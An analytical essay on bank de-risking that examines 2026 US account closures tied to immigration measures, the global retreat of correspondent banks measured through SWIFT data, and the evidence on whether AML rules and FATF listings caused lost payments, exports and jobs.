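In June 2026, the trade newspaper American Banker reported that banks in the United States had abruptly closed the accounts of more than 20,000 consumers in recent months (Berry, 2026, *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*). Experts told the newspaper they believed the banks were responding to the Trump administration's immigration policies.

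The article's chart appears to use complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance. If the 20,000 figure also comes from complaints, it does not count all closures, and without a normal level for comparison, readers cannot tell from it how unusual these months were. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* that the bureau received 6.6 million complaints of all kinds in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The bureau blamed abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers, so more complaints need not mean more closures. However, people without legal status may be afraid to complain to the government, so the true number of closures could be well above 20,000.

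Government policy had certainly changed. NCLC's *Top 10 Reasons Why Recent Trump Administration Efforts to Debank Immigrants* (2026), from an American consumer advocacy group, lists three measures:

- Executive Order 14406, dated May 19, told the Treasury and other agencies to write rules and guidance on how banks treat immigrants.
- An advisory from FinCEN and bank regulators on June 5 set out warning signs for banks.
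- A CFPB statement on June 8 advised lenders to count immigration status against an applicant's ability to repay.

The warning signs in the advisory include payments through labour brokers and, according to NCLC, opening an account with an individual taxpayer number when the applicant has no verified legal status. These numbers let people without a Social Security number pay tax. Carla Sanchez-Adams, a lawyer at NCLC, said in its *Featured News* (2026) that the advisory targets small businesses in agriculture, construction, domestic service and similar trades. If banks follow the advisory, they could end up treating a customer's occupation as a proxy for immigration status.

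The government did not order banks to close these accounts. Banks had expected the executive order to make them collect citizenship information, but according to PBS's *Treasury warns banks of red flags tied to customers*, it did not, nor did it encourage them to drop large groups of customers. But the article also says the measures discourage people who are in the country illegally from using the financial system. Newsday (2026) describes the measures as part of a push to remove undocumented workers from the banking system without explicitly requiring banks to do it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares them to Operation Choke Point, in which regulators in the 2010s pressed banks to drop payday lenders and pawnshops.

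The executive order came five weeks before Berry's article and the advisory less than three weeks before it, so neither can have caused closures from earlier in the year. But banks may have acted in advance, since they had heard a stricter order was coming.

AML screening and immigration policy are separate causes of account closures. A bank that closes an account because the payments look like laundering would do the same to a citizen with similar payments. If it closes the account because the customer may lack legal status, the payments can be ordinary. The June advisory presents signs of immigration status as signs of financial crime, so a bank's records may give financial crime as the reason for both kinds of closure.

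In the usual account of de-risking, honest migrants lose accounts as a by-product of the search for launderers. In the case of the 2026 closures, officials wanted some migrants to use banks less. Closures that resulted from this aim are closer to the intended result of a policy than to a side effect that banks or regulators overlooked.

Better data could help separate the causes of account closures. The Federal Reserve did not join the June advisory, so if pressure from supervisors caused closures, they should have increased more at banks under the other regulators. FinCEN's part in the advisory would weaken this contrast. Researchers could also compare customers who have taxpayer numbers with customers who make similar payments but have Social Security numbers. If only the first group lost accounts, ordinary transaction monitoring would be an unlikely explanation.

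*CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau plans to stop publishing customers' own descriptions of what happened, because it considers them one-sided. They are one-sided, but they are a public source of evidence and can include details of what the bank asked for and what it said when it closed the account.

### Are the flagged groups riskier?

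Banks can argue that some groups and routes carry more risk, and sometimes they are right. Police along the Mexican border identified "funnel accounts", which receive cash in one region and pay it out soon afterwards in another, and banks closed such accounts in response. A bank that ignored destination and cash use would miss some launderers, and AML rules expect banks to consider such factors.

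The number of suspicious activity reports is a poor measure of a group's money-laundering risk, because a bank will file more reports on a group it watches more closely, and a model trained on those reports will reproduce the difference. Even a real difference in risk may be a poor guide to most of a group's members. If two in 1,000 members of one group launder money and one in 1,000 members of another do, the first group is twice as risky, but 99.8% of its members do not launder money.

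The best test of whether a bank applies the same standard to two groups would compare customers just above the alert threshold. Suppose investigators review 1,000 such customers from each group without seeing their names or nationalities, and confirm the suspicion for 40 in one group and 120 in the other. The bank is then flagging the first group on weaker evidence. If the two numbers were about equal, the bank would have good grounds to say that it treats both groups by the same standard, even if one produces many more alerts. Comparing all alerts would be less reliable, because one group might contain more blatant cases.

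Such a test needs data that banks often lack. Banks would have to investigate a random sample of customers who raised no alert, to estimate how much laundering they miss in each group. They would also need outcomes decided outside the bank, such as convictions, because their own investigators may share the assumptions behind the alerts. Finally, they would need to record the reason for each account closure and the kind of customer it affected. Many firms could not tell the FCA how many customers from particular business sectors they had turned away or dropped, and some had recorded the reason for a large share of their decisions as "other".

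A cheaper check is to run real payments through the software twice, changing only the customer's nationality or the spelling of a name the second time, and count how many alerts change. This would reveal direct effects of nationality or spelling, like those Multerer and colleagues measured, but not the indirect effect of a rule about cash or transfer destinations.

Passing all these tests would show only that a bank's alerts are accurate. The bank could still close the account of an honest customer who was expensive to check. The FCA says that British firms may refuse or drop customers who are uneconomical to serve, except in the case of basic personal accounts.

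## How many correspondent links were cut, and how much money-laundering rules explain

A correspondent bank can close a foreign bank's account under the same exit rule it applies to any other customer. No public register records these closures, so researchers count payment messages on SWIFT, the network that carries most banks' instructions for cross-border payments. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, found that between 2011 and 2018 the number of active correspondents fell by 20% and the number of corridors in use fell from 10,800 to 9,800, while the value of payments rose.

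The messages reveal which countries lost links but not why a bank left.

### Counting payment messages

The fullest account of the method is FSB (2018), a data report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. The count uses instructions to pay a customer and instructions to move money between banks. If Ghanaian banks exchange such messages with three banks in the United States and two in Britain, Ghana has five active correspondents. A bank is counted once in each corridor where it is active, which is why the world total in December 2017 was 107,492 when only about 11,000 institutions used SWIFT.

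Older totals were even more inflated because they counted sent and received messages separately, and also separated the two kinds of message, so a busy bank could count four times in one corridor. This hid part of the decline. For example, if nine busy banks count four times each and a quieter one counts three times, the total is 39. If the quieter bank leaves, the number of banks falls by 10%, but the total falls by only 7.7%, to 36. The old method put the fall from January 2011 to the end of 2017 at 9%, and the corrected one puts it at 15.5%. Studies that used the old figures therefore understated the decline.

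Two banks can also exchange messages without either holding an account with the other. The sender's bank can tell the recipient's bank directly that money is coming and send the money through other banks where it does hold accounts. The recipient's bank still counts as an active correspondent. If the sender's bank later passes the message along the same chain as the money, the recipient's bank drops out of the count although no account has closed. Some banks did prefer sending both along one chain because they thought it safer for screening. The FSB found that the practice of sending them separately was stable worldwide, so it probably explains little of the global fall, though it could distort the figures for a single country.

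Among 92 banks that supplied complete records, the number of correspondent accounts fell by 7.5% between 2011 and June 2016. This is a smaller decline than in the corrected message count, which fell by about 12% between the start of 2011 and the end of 2016. The FSB also counted the account statements that correspondents send to respondents, and this number rose. The FSB attributes the rise to banks' growing demand for statements to help them manage their cash, and does not treat it as evidence of new relationships.

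### Where the links disappeared

The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) later published the series every year. The last edition, CPMI (2023), runs to 2022, since CPMI had promised the data only until 2023. Smets was still using the 2022 figures in October 2025. The worldwide total, summed from the counts for the CPMI's 22 sub-regions, fell by about a third between 2011 and 2022.

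| Region | Active correspondents, 2011–22 | Those used for dollar payments, 2011–22 | Average number of countries reached directly, December 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americas outside Northern America | −47.1% | −49.9% | 12.7 |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% | 21.2 |
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% | 24.1 |
| Europe outside Eastern Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% | 83.4 |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% | 63.3 |
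| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% | 42.9 |
| Northern America | −19.4% | −19.1% | 81.8 |

The same percentage loss matters much more in some places than in others. Africa and the richer part of Europe both lost 34.2% of their active correspondents, but a European country could still send payment messages directly to 83 others on average, and an African country to only 24. The worst losses were in small island regions. The Caribbean lost 52.1% of its active correspondents. Melanesia, which includes Fiji and Vanuatu, lost 62.6%, and 76% of those it used for dollars.

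The regional losses don't closely match money-laundering risk. Western Africa lost 22.5% of its correspondent links and Middle Africa 20.9%, both less than Western Europe's 31.4%. Liberia, the destination of the $200 transfer described earlier, lost only 7%, and the value of its payments rose by 72%. Shared payment systems and a 9.2% fall in the number of European Union banks between 2012 and 2015 reduced Europe's need for correspondents. But they don't explain why African countries, which many banks regard as risky, kept a larger share of their links than South America, which lost half.

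Few places were cut off completely. According to CPMI's *New correspondent banking data*, most jurisdictions still had more than 100 active correspondent relationships in 2018. By 2022, the decline had slowed in some regions. Asia lost 1.7% that year, compared with 5.2% in 2017, but the Caribbean lost 10.1%, its largest annual decline in the series.

### Which countries lost the most

Rice and von Peter tried to explain the differences between countries with a linear regression, which estimates how much each of several characteristics goes with a larger or smaller loss when the others are held equal. In simplified form,

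change in correspondents = a + b × growth + c × trade + d × risk + error.

The change is the percentage change in a country's active correspondents from 2012 to 2018, which averaged −24%. The term a is the part of the change common to all countries. Risk stands for several separate measures, including FATF listing and an index of perceived corruption.

Countries that the FATF repeatedly designated as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more of their correspondents than otherwise similar countries. That designation is more serious than being on the grey list of monitored countries, where shorter periods had a weak effect, if any. Perceived corruption was the most robust of the risk measures. A country that scored 20 points worse on the corruption index, about one standard deviation, lost about 4% more. Stronger economic growth was associated with smaller losses, as was trade growth,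 though less consistently.

Some of the other results don't fit a simple explanation based on risk. Years under US sanctions did not have the expected effect, and a few long-sanctioned countries, such as South Sudan, gained correspondents. Offshore financial centres lost 11 points more than other places, but this difference disappeared when the regression included the risk measures, partly because several prominent centres then dropped out of the sample. Countries where more people paid bills by mobile phone lost fewer correspondents. Rice and von Peter estimate that raising the share of people who did so from the average to Kenya's 19% would have halved the average loss. Phone payments probably reflect some other feature of these economies, since they are unlikely to have had so large an effect themselves.

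Comparing countries at one time can't show how much of the retreat AML rules caused. Suppose fear of American fines led banks to cut 15% of their links in every country, and they cut another 5% in half the countries because those were high-risk. Only the 5% would appear in the regression as an effect of risk. The 15% would be included in the constant, a, along with the effects of everything else that affected all countries equally, such as new capital rules. The estimates of a were negative, which Rice and von Peter take as a sign of how general the retreat was.

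The method can also overstate the effect of AML rules. Syria and Yemen were on the FATF's high-risk list, but they were also at war and their economies were shrinking, so banks might have left for lack of business. Causation may also run the other way, since a country that loses its correspondents may trade less and grow more slowly. Rice and von Peter call their analysis preliminary and add that a linear regression may miss cases in which banks drop a whole region together.

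A survey for FSB (2017) counted departures differently. It covered 345 banks in 48 jurisdictions and measured what share of the surveyed correspondents serving a country left between January 2011 and June 2016:

| Group of countries | Share of surveyed correspondents lost |
| --- | --- |
| North Korea and Iran | 79% |
| 20 that the FATF had never assessed | 43% |
| Afghanistan and Cambodia, which the FATF had named in 2014 for slow progress | 40% |
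| 55 with a GDP below $10 billion | 29% |
| World average | 18% |
| 20 under FATF monitoring in 2011 | 12% |
| The 15 largest economies | 3% |

Countries under monitoring lost fewer correspondents than the average country. The FSB suggests that listing does no lasting harm if a country corrects the problem in time. The figures for countries with the most serious listings come from very few cases. Afghanistan lost 57% of its correspondents and Cambodia lost 23%, while North Korea and Iran were under heavy sanctions.

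The size of the economy made a large difference in this survey but mattered little in the regression. This may be because the survey covered a sample of banks that included the large international ones, while the regression used messages from every bank on SWIFT. A large international bank has the most to save by leaving a market where it does little business, and a smaller bank may take over some of the traffic.

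### What banks and officials say

Surveys that ask directly about motives seem to give conflicting results. In 2015 the World Bank published a survey of 20 large international banks, 170 local and regional banks and 110 banking authorities. The detailed results here come from *Heat versus Light* (Nance, Tsingou and Kay, 2021), which puts the number of large banks at 24. For its 2017 survey, the FSB asked banks how many closures each cause accounted for, and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, reports the shares. For *Broken Relationships* (2023), Borchert, De Haas and colleagues surveyed respondent banks in 2019 together with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which lends mainly in eastern Europe and nearby regions.

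| Survey | Who answered | AML reasons | Other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Bank | Large international banks | 95% named laundering and terrorist-financing concerns | |
| World Bank | Local and regional banks | 19% named these concerns | Ranked profitability, risk appetite and changes at the correspondent higher |
| World Bank | Banking authorities | 48% named these concerns | 64% profitability, 55% risk appetite |
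| FSB | Banks in 48 jurisdictions | About 20% of closures, including sanctions | 40% business strategy, 20% profitability, 20% risk appetite |
| EBRD | 91 respondent banks | 32% named stricter AML enforcement | 37% too little business to justify the added due diligence, 3% less demand from customers |

The World Bank's 95% is a share of banks and the FSB's 20% is a share of closures, so both can be right. Suppose 20 banks each close 50 accounts, and 19 of them each close ten of those accounts because of AML concerns. Then 95% of the banks name AML as a reason, but it accounts for only 190 of the 1,000 closures, or 19%. The World Bank's figure therefore shows that nearly every large bank had some AML concerns, but gives little indication of how many accounts were closed because of them.

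The FSB's shares are uncertain because sources disagree about what they measure. Rice and von Peter report that about 40% of banks in the survey cited strategy, about a third cited profitability or the cost of due diligence, and 22% cited compliance and reputation. The Center for Global Development treats the figures as shares of closures, not banks. Both rank business strategy first. The FSB says that a single closure may have several causes.

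The FSB's "business strategy" category covers industry consolidation and the closing of dormant accounts, as well as decisions to leave a market. A dormant account brings in almost nothing, but the correspondent must still keep its file on the respondent up to date. A bank might have left such an account open in case the customer came back when due diligence was cheap, but closed it once due diligence became expensive. The bank could honestly record the closure as business strategy even though an AML rule had made it worthwhile. The FSB's 20% therefore probably underestimates the share of closures that would not have happened without the AML rules.

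Each group surveyed also has reasons to favor a particular explanation. Large banks pay the fines and want lighter rules. Authorities may not want to blame their own supervision. Local banks were not present when the correspondent decided to leave, and a weak one might prefer to believe that its business was too small than that its controls were poor. In the FSB survey, too, local banks cited AML less often than correspondents did.

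The EBRD survey relies on banks' own answers. Of the 131 banks invited across 28 economies, 69% completed the questionnaire. Borchert and colleagues conclude that due diligence costs and concerns about AML compliance, rather than falling demand, caused the decline in correspondent links.

That reading fits the 3% who cited lower demand. But the most common answer, at 37%, combined two causes, that the business was too small and that the checks were too expensive. A respondent who believed only the first would probably have chosen this answer and so appeared to blame due diligence as well. The banks were also looking back over ten years, and de-risking had been a common topic in the trade for the last five, so their answers may partly repeat what others in the trade were saying by 2019.

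### The case for a commercial retreat

Nance and colleagues accept that banks cut their links, but they doubt that AML enforcement was the main cause. The IMF traced the retreat to the 2008 financial crisis, after which banks concentrated on their most important markets and had to hold more capital. On this view, correspondent banking had become less attractive for reasons unrelated to crime, and the AML rules gave banks a respectable explanation for leaving when they would have left anyway.

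Blaming anti-money-laundering (AML) rules was also useful to the banks. If they had said they left the Caribbean because profits were low, regulators might have told them to charge more or accept lower profits. By blaming the rules, they could turn complaints from the countries they had left into pressure for lighter regulation. Nance and colleagues observe that de-risking did more for AML reform than years of strong criticism that the rules hardly worked. Banks therefore had a motive to exaggerate the effect of the rules, though their explanation may still be partly right.

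Their main evidence is timing. They say the number of correspondents had been falling since at least 2011, before HSBC's penalty of December 2012 and the larger ones that followed. People began to connect de-risking with AML later still. Of 2,170 news items that mentioned both de-risking and laundering, 98% appeared after the start of 2013, though banks may have acted before journalists noticed. The fines mostly punished sanctions violations or years of serious failures, as the earlier section on penalties explains.

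They also argue that the predicted damage often did not occur. Between 2011 and 2019 the number of payment messages rose by about 45% and their total value by about 22%. Vanuatu lost 57.8% of its correspondents while the value of its payments rose by 65.4%. The average price of sending remittances fell. A 2016 survey of American non-profits found that Europe was the most common destination for delayed transfers. If fear of terrorist financing were the cause, one would expect it to be the Middle East and North Africa. But the survey did not adjust for the number of transfers sent to each region, so Europe may have had more delays because it received more transfers.

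Averages also hide the 78 of 228 jurisdictions where the total value of payments fell, including every Caribbean offshore centre that Nance and colleagues list. They acknowledge the more basic problem that nobody knows how much payments would have grown if the correspondents had stayed.

### Did the decline begin before the fines?

The corrected SWIFT data weakens the argument about timing. The FSB ran a statistical test for dates when the trend changed and found one in July 2012. The number of active correspondents rose by 0.2% in the 18 months before that date, then fell by 16% by the end of 2017. Also in July 2012, five months before the penalty, a US Senate committee published its report on HSBC's laundering failures. Banks could read the report, and their lawyers would have known about the investigation earlier.

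The coincidence is weak evidence by itself. The euro area debt crisis peaked that same summer, and European banks were looking for business to drop. The exact month is also uncertain, because the SWIFT data for 2011 and 2012 had extraction errors that the FSB had to correct. The decline may also have begun before the SWIFT series starts. The data firm Accuity counted 25% fewer correspondent relationships in 2016 than in 2009, about twice the fall in the SWIFT data from 2011 to 2016. If the two sources measure roughly the same thing, a large part of the loss came in 2009 and 2010, which supports the commercial explanation.

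The trend changed again around March 2014. The number of corridors fell by only 0.4% in the three years before then, but by 7.1% from then until the end of 2017. Borchert and colleagues point to the $8.9 billion penalty that BNP Paribas received in June 2014, for which it had set aside only $1.1 billion. But the break in the data comes three months earlier, so the fine itself can't have caused it, though banks may have anticipated a tougher policy.

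Borchert and colleagues also rely on a rise in concentration after 2014. They apply the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same amount, to the number of active correspondents in each corridor. It was stable until 2014 and then rose steadily, which they read as a sign that fewer banks were handling the business within each corridor. But the coefficient measures how unevenly banks are spread across corridors, so it doesn't change if every corridor loses the same share of its banks. For example, two corridors with 10 and 90 banks have a coefficient of 0.40. It stays at 0.40 if both lose a fifth of their banks, and rises to 0.45 if the small corridor loses half of its banks and the large one loses none.

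The rise means correspondents became more unevenly spread across corridors, probably because the thinly served ones lost proportionally more. The FSB describes the rise in similar terms, calling it slight and dating it from April 2015. A higher fixed cost of due diligence would have this effect, because small corridors have less revenue to cover it. But a bank concentrating on its main markets for purely commercial reasons would leave the same corridors. The timing gives some support to enforcement as the cause, since the financial crisis was by then six years old, but new capital rules were still taking effect.

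American authorities imposed the largest penalties, and their power comes largely from control over access to dollars. If fear of those penalties had driven the retreat, dollar links should have fallen much more than links in other currencies. From 2011 to 2017 dollar links fell by 23%, only slightly more than the 20.8% fall in euro links, while sterling links fell by 13.4%. Some euro links may have disappeared because of Europe's common payment systems, so the small gap between dollars and euros could understate the American effect. Even so, fear of American penalties alone seems unlikely to explain the retreat.

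The price of the service is better evidence about demand. Respondent banks in the EBRD survey that kept their access reported that its cost rose by 35% on average between 2017 and 2019. Falling demand normally lowers prices, so fewer links at higher prices suggest that correspondents had become less willing to supply them. This rules out a simple lack of demand but fits both higher compliance costs and a strategic decision to leave the business.

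### Longer chains and the growth of payments

The growth in payments is weaker evidence than it seems, because one payment can produce several messages. Suppose a bank in Samoa sends $1,000 directly to a bank in New Zealand. SWIFT records one cross-border message worth $1,000. If the Samoan bank loses that link and has to send the money through Australia, SWIFT records two messages worth $2,000 in total. The official figures for this payment double, although the customer has sent the same amount and may have paid a second fee.

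The CPMI says its data cannot be used to identify which messages belong to the same chain, but there are indirect signs that chains became longer. A quarter of the banks in the FSB survey said they had rerouted payments through different countries since 2011. Borchert and colleagues found that American and German banks made up 73% of correspondents in 2013 and 60% in 2019. They also found that banks elsewhere only partly filled the gap, through longer and more expensive chains.

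Small and medium-sized banks lost more of their correspondents than large banks did. A typical small bank in the FSB survey sent transfers averaging $42,400, compared with $2.4 million at a typical large bank. Rerouting the payments of small and medium-sized banks would therefore add many messages but relatively little value. This is consistent with the growth figures, which show the number of messages growing about twice as fast as their value.

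Longer chains are unlikely to account for all the growth, though. If an average payment took 1.5 messages in 2011, it would have had to take almost 2.2 by 2019 to produce a 45% rise with no additional payments. Longer chains are even less likely to explain the increase in value, since most of the value comes from large banks, which lost the fewest links. Nance and colleagues are probably right that payments worldwide did not shrink. But a 22% rise in value over eight years is only 2.5% a year before adjusting for inflation, and for a small country whose banks now pay through intermediaries, most of the recorded growth may come from counting the same payments more than once.

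Longer routes also explain how so many links could disappear without whole countries losing access. Rice and von Peter used banks' deposits with one another to estimate which countries could still reach each other in 2018. Of nearly 46,000 possible country pairs, at least 14% had a direct connection, another 74% could connect through one other country and 6% through two. Eight destinations could not receive payments by these routes, and four of them, all Pacific islands, could not send any. The estimate assumes that every bank along the way will pass the payment on, but a bank worried about its respondents' customers may refuse.

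### Crime risk, compliance cost and fear of penalties

When a bank tells a survey that it ended a correspondent relationship because of "AML concerns", it may mean that the respondent bank was handling dirty money, that the respondent was honest but too expensive to check, or that it feared a penalty out of proportion to anything the respondent was likely to do. In the exit rule, R < D + nk + pF, compliance costs are the terms D and nk, and fear of penalties is pF. Real crime risk enters the rule indirectly, by increasing the number of alerts, the work needed to check the respondent and the chance of a fine.

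The distinction matters because AML rules are supposed to make banks leave in the first case. Latvia lost 51% of its correspondents between 2011 and 2022, and the value of its payments fell by 82%, after scandals over the foreign money that passed through its banks. Much of that decline was probably a success. Rice and von Peter likewise describe part of the global decline as an intended result of efforts to clean up the financial system. A count of lost correspondents combines Latvia's losses with those of Pacific islands, although the two are different problems.

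Each cause should produce a different pattern of exits. If crime risk drives them, correspondents should drop the badly run banks in a country, keep the well-run ones, and return when controls improve. If compliance cost drives them, correspondents should cut small relationships even where the risk is low. The 29% loss in small economies fits this pattern, although low revenue alone could have the same effect. If fear of penalties drives them, exits should follow soon after news of a large fine, mostly at banks within reach of the authority that imposed it, and should extend to respondents that merely resemble the ones in the case.

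The public data is too coarse for these tests. For individual countries, the CPMI publishes percentage changes in the number of correspondents but does not name the banks or break the numbers down by corridor. With bank-level records, a researcher could find respondents that had accounts with both an American correspondent and one that did little business in the United States, and see which of the two closed the account after 2014. Both correspondents would face the same crime risk from the respondent and earn similar revenue. If the American banks left far more often, the likely reason would be fear of American penalties or the cost of American rules. To separate those two, the researcher would also need to know how much each correspondent spent on checks.

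## Measured effects on payments, exports and jobs

The loss of correspondent banks harms people outside banking only if it reduces payments, sales or jobs. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) calculate that between 2012 and 2015 each 1% fall in the number of a country's correspondent banks was associated with a 0.8% fall in the number of its cross-border payments and a 1.3% fall in their value. Either decline could have caused the other, so researchers look for a change that began outside the local economy on a known date, such as a country's addition to the grey list.

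### Payments into grey-listed countries

Collin and colleagues combined the dates of grey-listings with monthly SWIFT counts of customer payments between countries, from 2004 to mid-2014. After a country was listed, the rest of the world sent it 7–10% fewer payments. The number of payments it sent abroad did not change consistently.

A country that had been receiving 100,000 payments a month would thus receive 90,000 to 93,000. A $200 transfer counts the same as a $2 million invoice payment, so this figure doesn't measure how much money stopped arriving. If banks mainly refused small payments, the total value would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of payments.

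A fall only in payments received fits better with foreign banks refusing or delaying individual transfers, or with customers giving up on them, than with correspondents closing the accounts of the listed country's banks. Account closures should have made payments harder in both directions.

Collin and colleagues found no sign that payments from countries with strict AML enforcement fell most, as would be expected if fear of regulators caused the fall. Payments from countries with weak AML institutions were more likely to decline. This may be because a payment between two such countries often passes through a large correspondent bank elsewhere, which then sees a risky country at each end. But the result still counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which banks under the toughest regulators make most of the cuts.

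The main weakness is that the FATF doesn't choose countries at random, and a government that neglects financial supervision may have other problems that reduce payments at about the same time. Collin and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods in October 2016, which made it harder to pick favourable results, though their December paper did not fully follow the plan. They found only limited evidence that the fall in payments reduced trade.

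### A result that depended on ten countries

In 2019 the political scientist Julia Morse reported that being listed by the FATF reduced cross-border bank liabilities (mainly deposits and debt securities). Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-examined her data in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*. The data covered 47 countries that had been on one of the FATF's lists between 2010 and 2015, but her regression used only ten of them. It dropped every quarter with a missing control variable, which reduced the number of observations from 3,288 to 656.

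Case-Ruchala and Nance then compared listed and unlisted quarters without the control variables. Liabilities still fell significantly after listing among the ten countries and their comparison group, but did not change significantly among all 47. The original result therefore came from the choice of countries and depended little on the controls. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment, which they had expected to react faster than deposits because investors can sell securities at any time.

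This shows that the earlier finding was fragile, but it doesn't show that listing is harmless. If liabilities fell by 10% in ten countries and stayed the same in the other 37, the average fall would be only 2.1%, which is easy to miss amid the normal variation in banking data. The full-sample test also has no controls, so a listing that coincided with a recovery or a recession could distort the result. Nance is also the lead writer of *Heat versus Light*, so these two sceptical papers are not fully independent.

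Other early studies had mixed results. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, cite a study of 38 tax havens that found little effect and a study of 126 countries that found no consistent effect on foreign banks' claims. They suspect that annual figures hid the response, because a sharp drop in one quarter can disappear in a yearly total.

### The jump at publication

Lagarda and Verastegui, of the Inter-American Development Bank, used quarterly data instead. Their sample has 86 countries, 45 of which joined the grey list between 2000 and 2024. They measured currency trading, capital flows from national accounts, and the value of transfers in a proprietary record of interbank messages for 2010–2017.

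Banks have months of warning before FATF lists a country. FATF evaluators spend about ten working days there, and member governments discuss the report at least 27 weeks later. Some banks and investors may cut back during that time, so Lagarda and Verastegui made two estimates, one that includes these early reactions and one that tries to exclude them.

The broader estimate compares inflows in the listing quarter and up to three quarters on either side with the level expected from the country's usual inflows, world conditions and a set of economic indicators. A statistical procedure chose the indicators, which leaves researchers less room to pick the ones that give the answer they want. Inflows through banks and capital inflows were lower than expected by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, this would be $130 million to $260 million a quarter. The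 loss is much larger as a share of inflows. If inflows normally equal 20% of GDP, a loss of 2% of GDP is a tenth of them.

The estimated fall in banking inflows depends heavily on which indicators are included. With none, it was not statistically significant, and with the fullest set it was 2.1% to 2.3% of quarterly GDP. Part of this increase came when US interest rates were added, which is puzzling. The equation has a separate term for each quarter, which should already absorb anything that affects all countries alike, including US rates. The regressions may have used coarser time terms than the equation shows.

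The narrower estimate uses a method called regression discontinuity in time. The researcher fits one line to the quarters before an event and another to the quarters after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the date of the event. Suppose inflows were 8.0%, 8.2%, 8.4% and 8.6% of GDP in the four quarters before a listing, fell to 7.5% in the listing quarter, and then rose by 0.2 percentage points a quarter. The earlier trend would have put inflows at 8.8% in the listing quarter, so the estimated effect is a drop of 1.3 points. Comparing the average of the four quarters before the listing with the average of the four quarters starting with it would show a drop of only 0.5 points, because growth over the period would hide most of the effect.

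In the real data, the gap at publication was 1.2 to 1.4 points. Lagarda and Verastegui consider this a lower bound, because any bank that had already withdrawn would have lowered the first line. It is a lower bound only if nothing else reduced inflows at the same time. The method cannot separate the effect of a listing in February from that of a credit downgrade in March, since both fall in the same quarter. With 45 countries listed on many different dates, the effects of unrelated events should mostly average out, but those of events that tend to accompany listings would not.

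In Lagarda and Verastegui's explanation, many banks store country risk ratings in automated compliance systems and usually update them only when the FATF publishes its list. After a listing, payments that used to go through automatically go to a queue for manual checks, which adds cost and delay. If so, a listing would affect a country's payments much as a higher country score affects a bank's customers.

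But they infer this response from the timing, and their data contains no alerts, country ratings or queues. A fund manager who reads the list and cancels a bond purchase would also reduce inflows at publication, without any software. In some of their estimates, capital outflows also rose, by about 1.8% of quarterly GDP. A payment filter would not by itself push money out of a country, so investors were probably reacting too, although the results for outflows are less reliable. Banks' records of how many payments they stopped for manual review before and after publication would be much better evidence of an automated response.

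Countries that left the list regained 40% to 70% of the inflows they had lost. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the shortfall to the cost of rebuilding correspondent relationships. However, their main comparison covers at most three quarters after delisting, so a full recovery that took two years would also look partial.

The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, which may help explain why studies with different samples disagree. The figures cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have arrived as cash, through informal transfer networks or in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). In that case, countries lost less than the figures suggest, and their authorities could see less of the money they received.

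### When a local bank loses its correspondent

Exporters need correspondent banks for letters of credit as well as for receiving payments. A furniture maker in Bosnia may not want to ship goods to a new foreign customer before being paid, and the customer may not want to pay before the goods have left. With a letter of credit, the customer's bank promises to pay once the furniture maker presents documents proving shipment. The two firms' banks usually rely on correspondents to handle the documents and the money. A local bank that loses its correspondent may be unable to offer this service.

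Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey from 2011 to 2020. They had surveyed banks about lost correspondent banks, and they mapped the surveyed banks' branches and the firms nearby. The 2023 version of the study counts exporters as affected if at least one bank with a branch in their town had lost a correspondent, and mainly compares them with exporters in towns where no bank had yet lost one.

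Like the study of Italian bank inspections, this one uses difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between affected towns and others. If average exports fall from 100 to 95 in affected towns and rise from 100 to 110 in the others, the estimated effect is a loss of 15, because exports in the affected towns would presumably have grown by 10 as well. The towns can differ at the start, but the estimate is valid only if their exports would have moved in parallel had no correspondent bank left. Borchert and colleagues found no systematic difference in the earlier trends, and they adjusted for the financial strength and lending of local banks.

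Comparing towns helps show whether firms could easily switch banks, because a town's average includes both firms whose own bank kept all its correspondents and firms that moved to such a bank after losing service. Exporters in affected towns became less likely to keep exporting, and those that continued sold less abroad, which suggests that switching was not easy. Higher sales at home made up for only part of the lost exports, so total revenue fell, and firms later cut jobs.

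The newer version, forthcoming in the *Review of Financial Studies*, also links each firm to its main bank. Two of the researchers, Borchert and De Haas, summarise the results in a column that IPP Media reprinted as *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024). The researchers compared each affected firm with others that had similar exports, assets and productivity beforehand. After its main bank lost a correspondent, a firm's chance of still exporting was 5.2 percentage points lower in the short term and 19.8 points lower after four years. Export revenue after four years was 57% lower than at comparable firms.

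If 80 of every 100 unaffected exporters were still selling abroad after four years, about 60 of every 100 affected exporters would be. An affected firm that would otherwise have exported €1 million of goods would have exported €430,000.

The effects on revenue and jobs depended on whether firms could sell more at home. Some did, but many others lost revenue, laid off workers or closed. The column does not quantify these losses. In the forthcoming article, Borchert and colleagues also report lower total revenue and employment, with small and medium-sized firms suffering most from the loss of exports. The column adds that younger firms had particular trouble finding another bank, and that the damage was worse when a bank started with few correspondents.

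The 57% effect is very large, and the lost correspondent may not have caused all of it. Correspondents choose which banks to leave, and they may have dropped badly run banks whose customers were about to struggle anyway. Matching adjusts for differences that appear in firms' accounts, but a correspondent may have known something about the bank's customers that their accounts did not show. Some of the lost exports may also have been fictitious, if the correspondent left because the bank's clients were using false invoices to move money.

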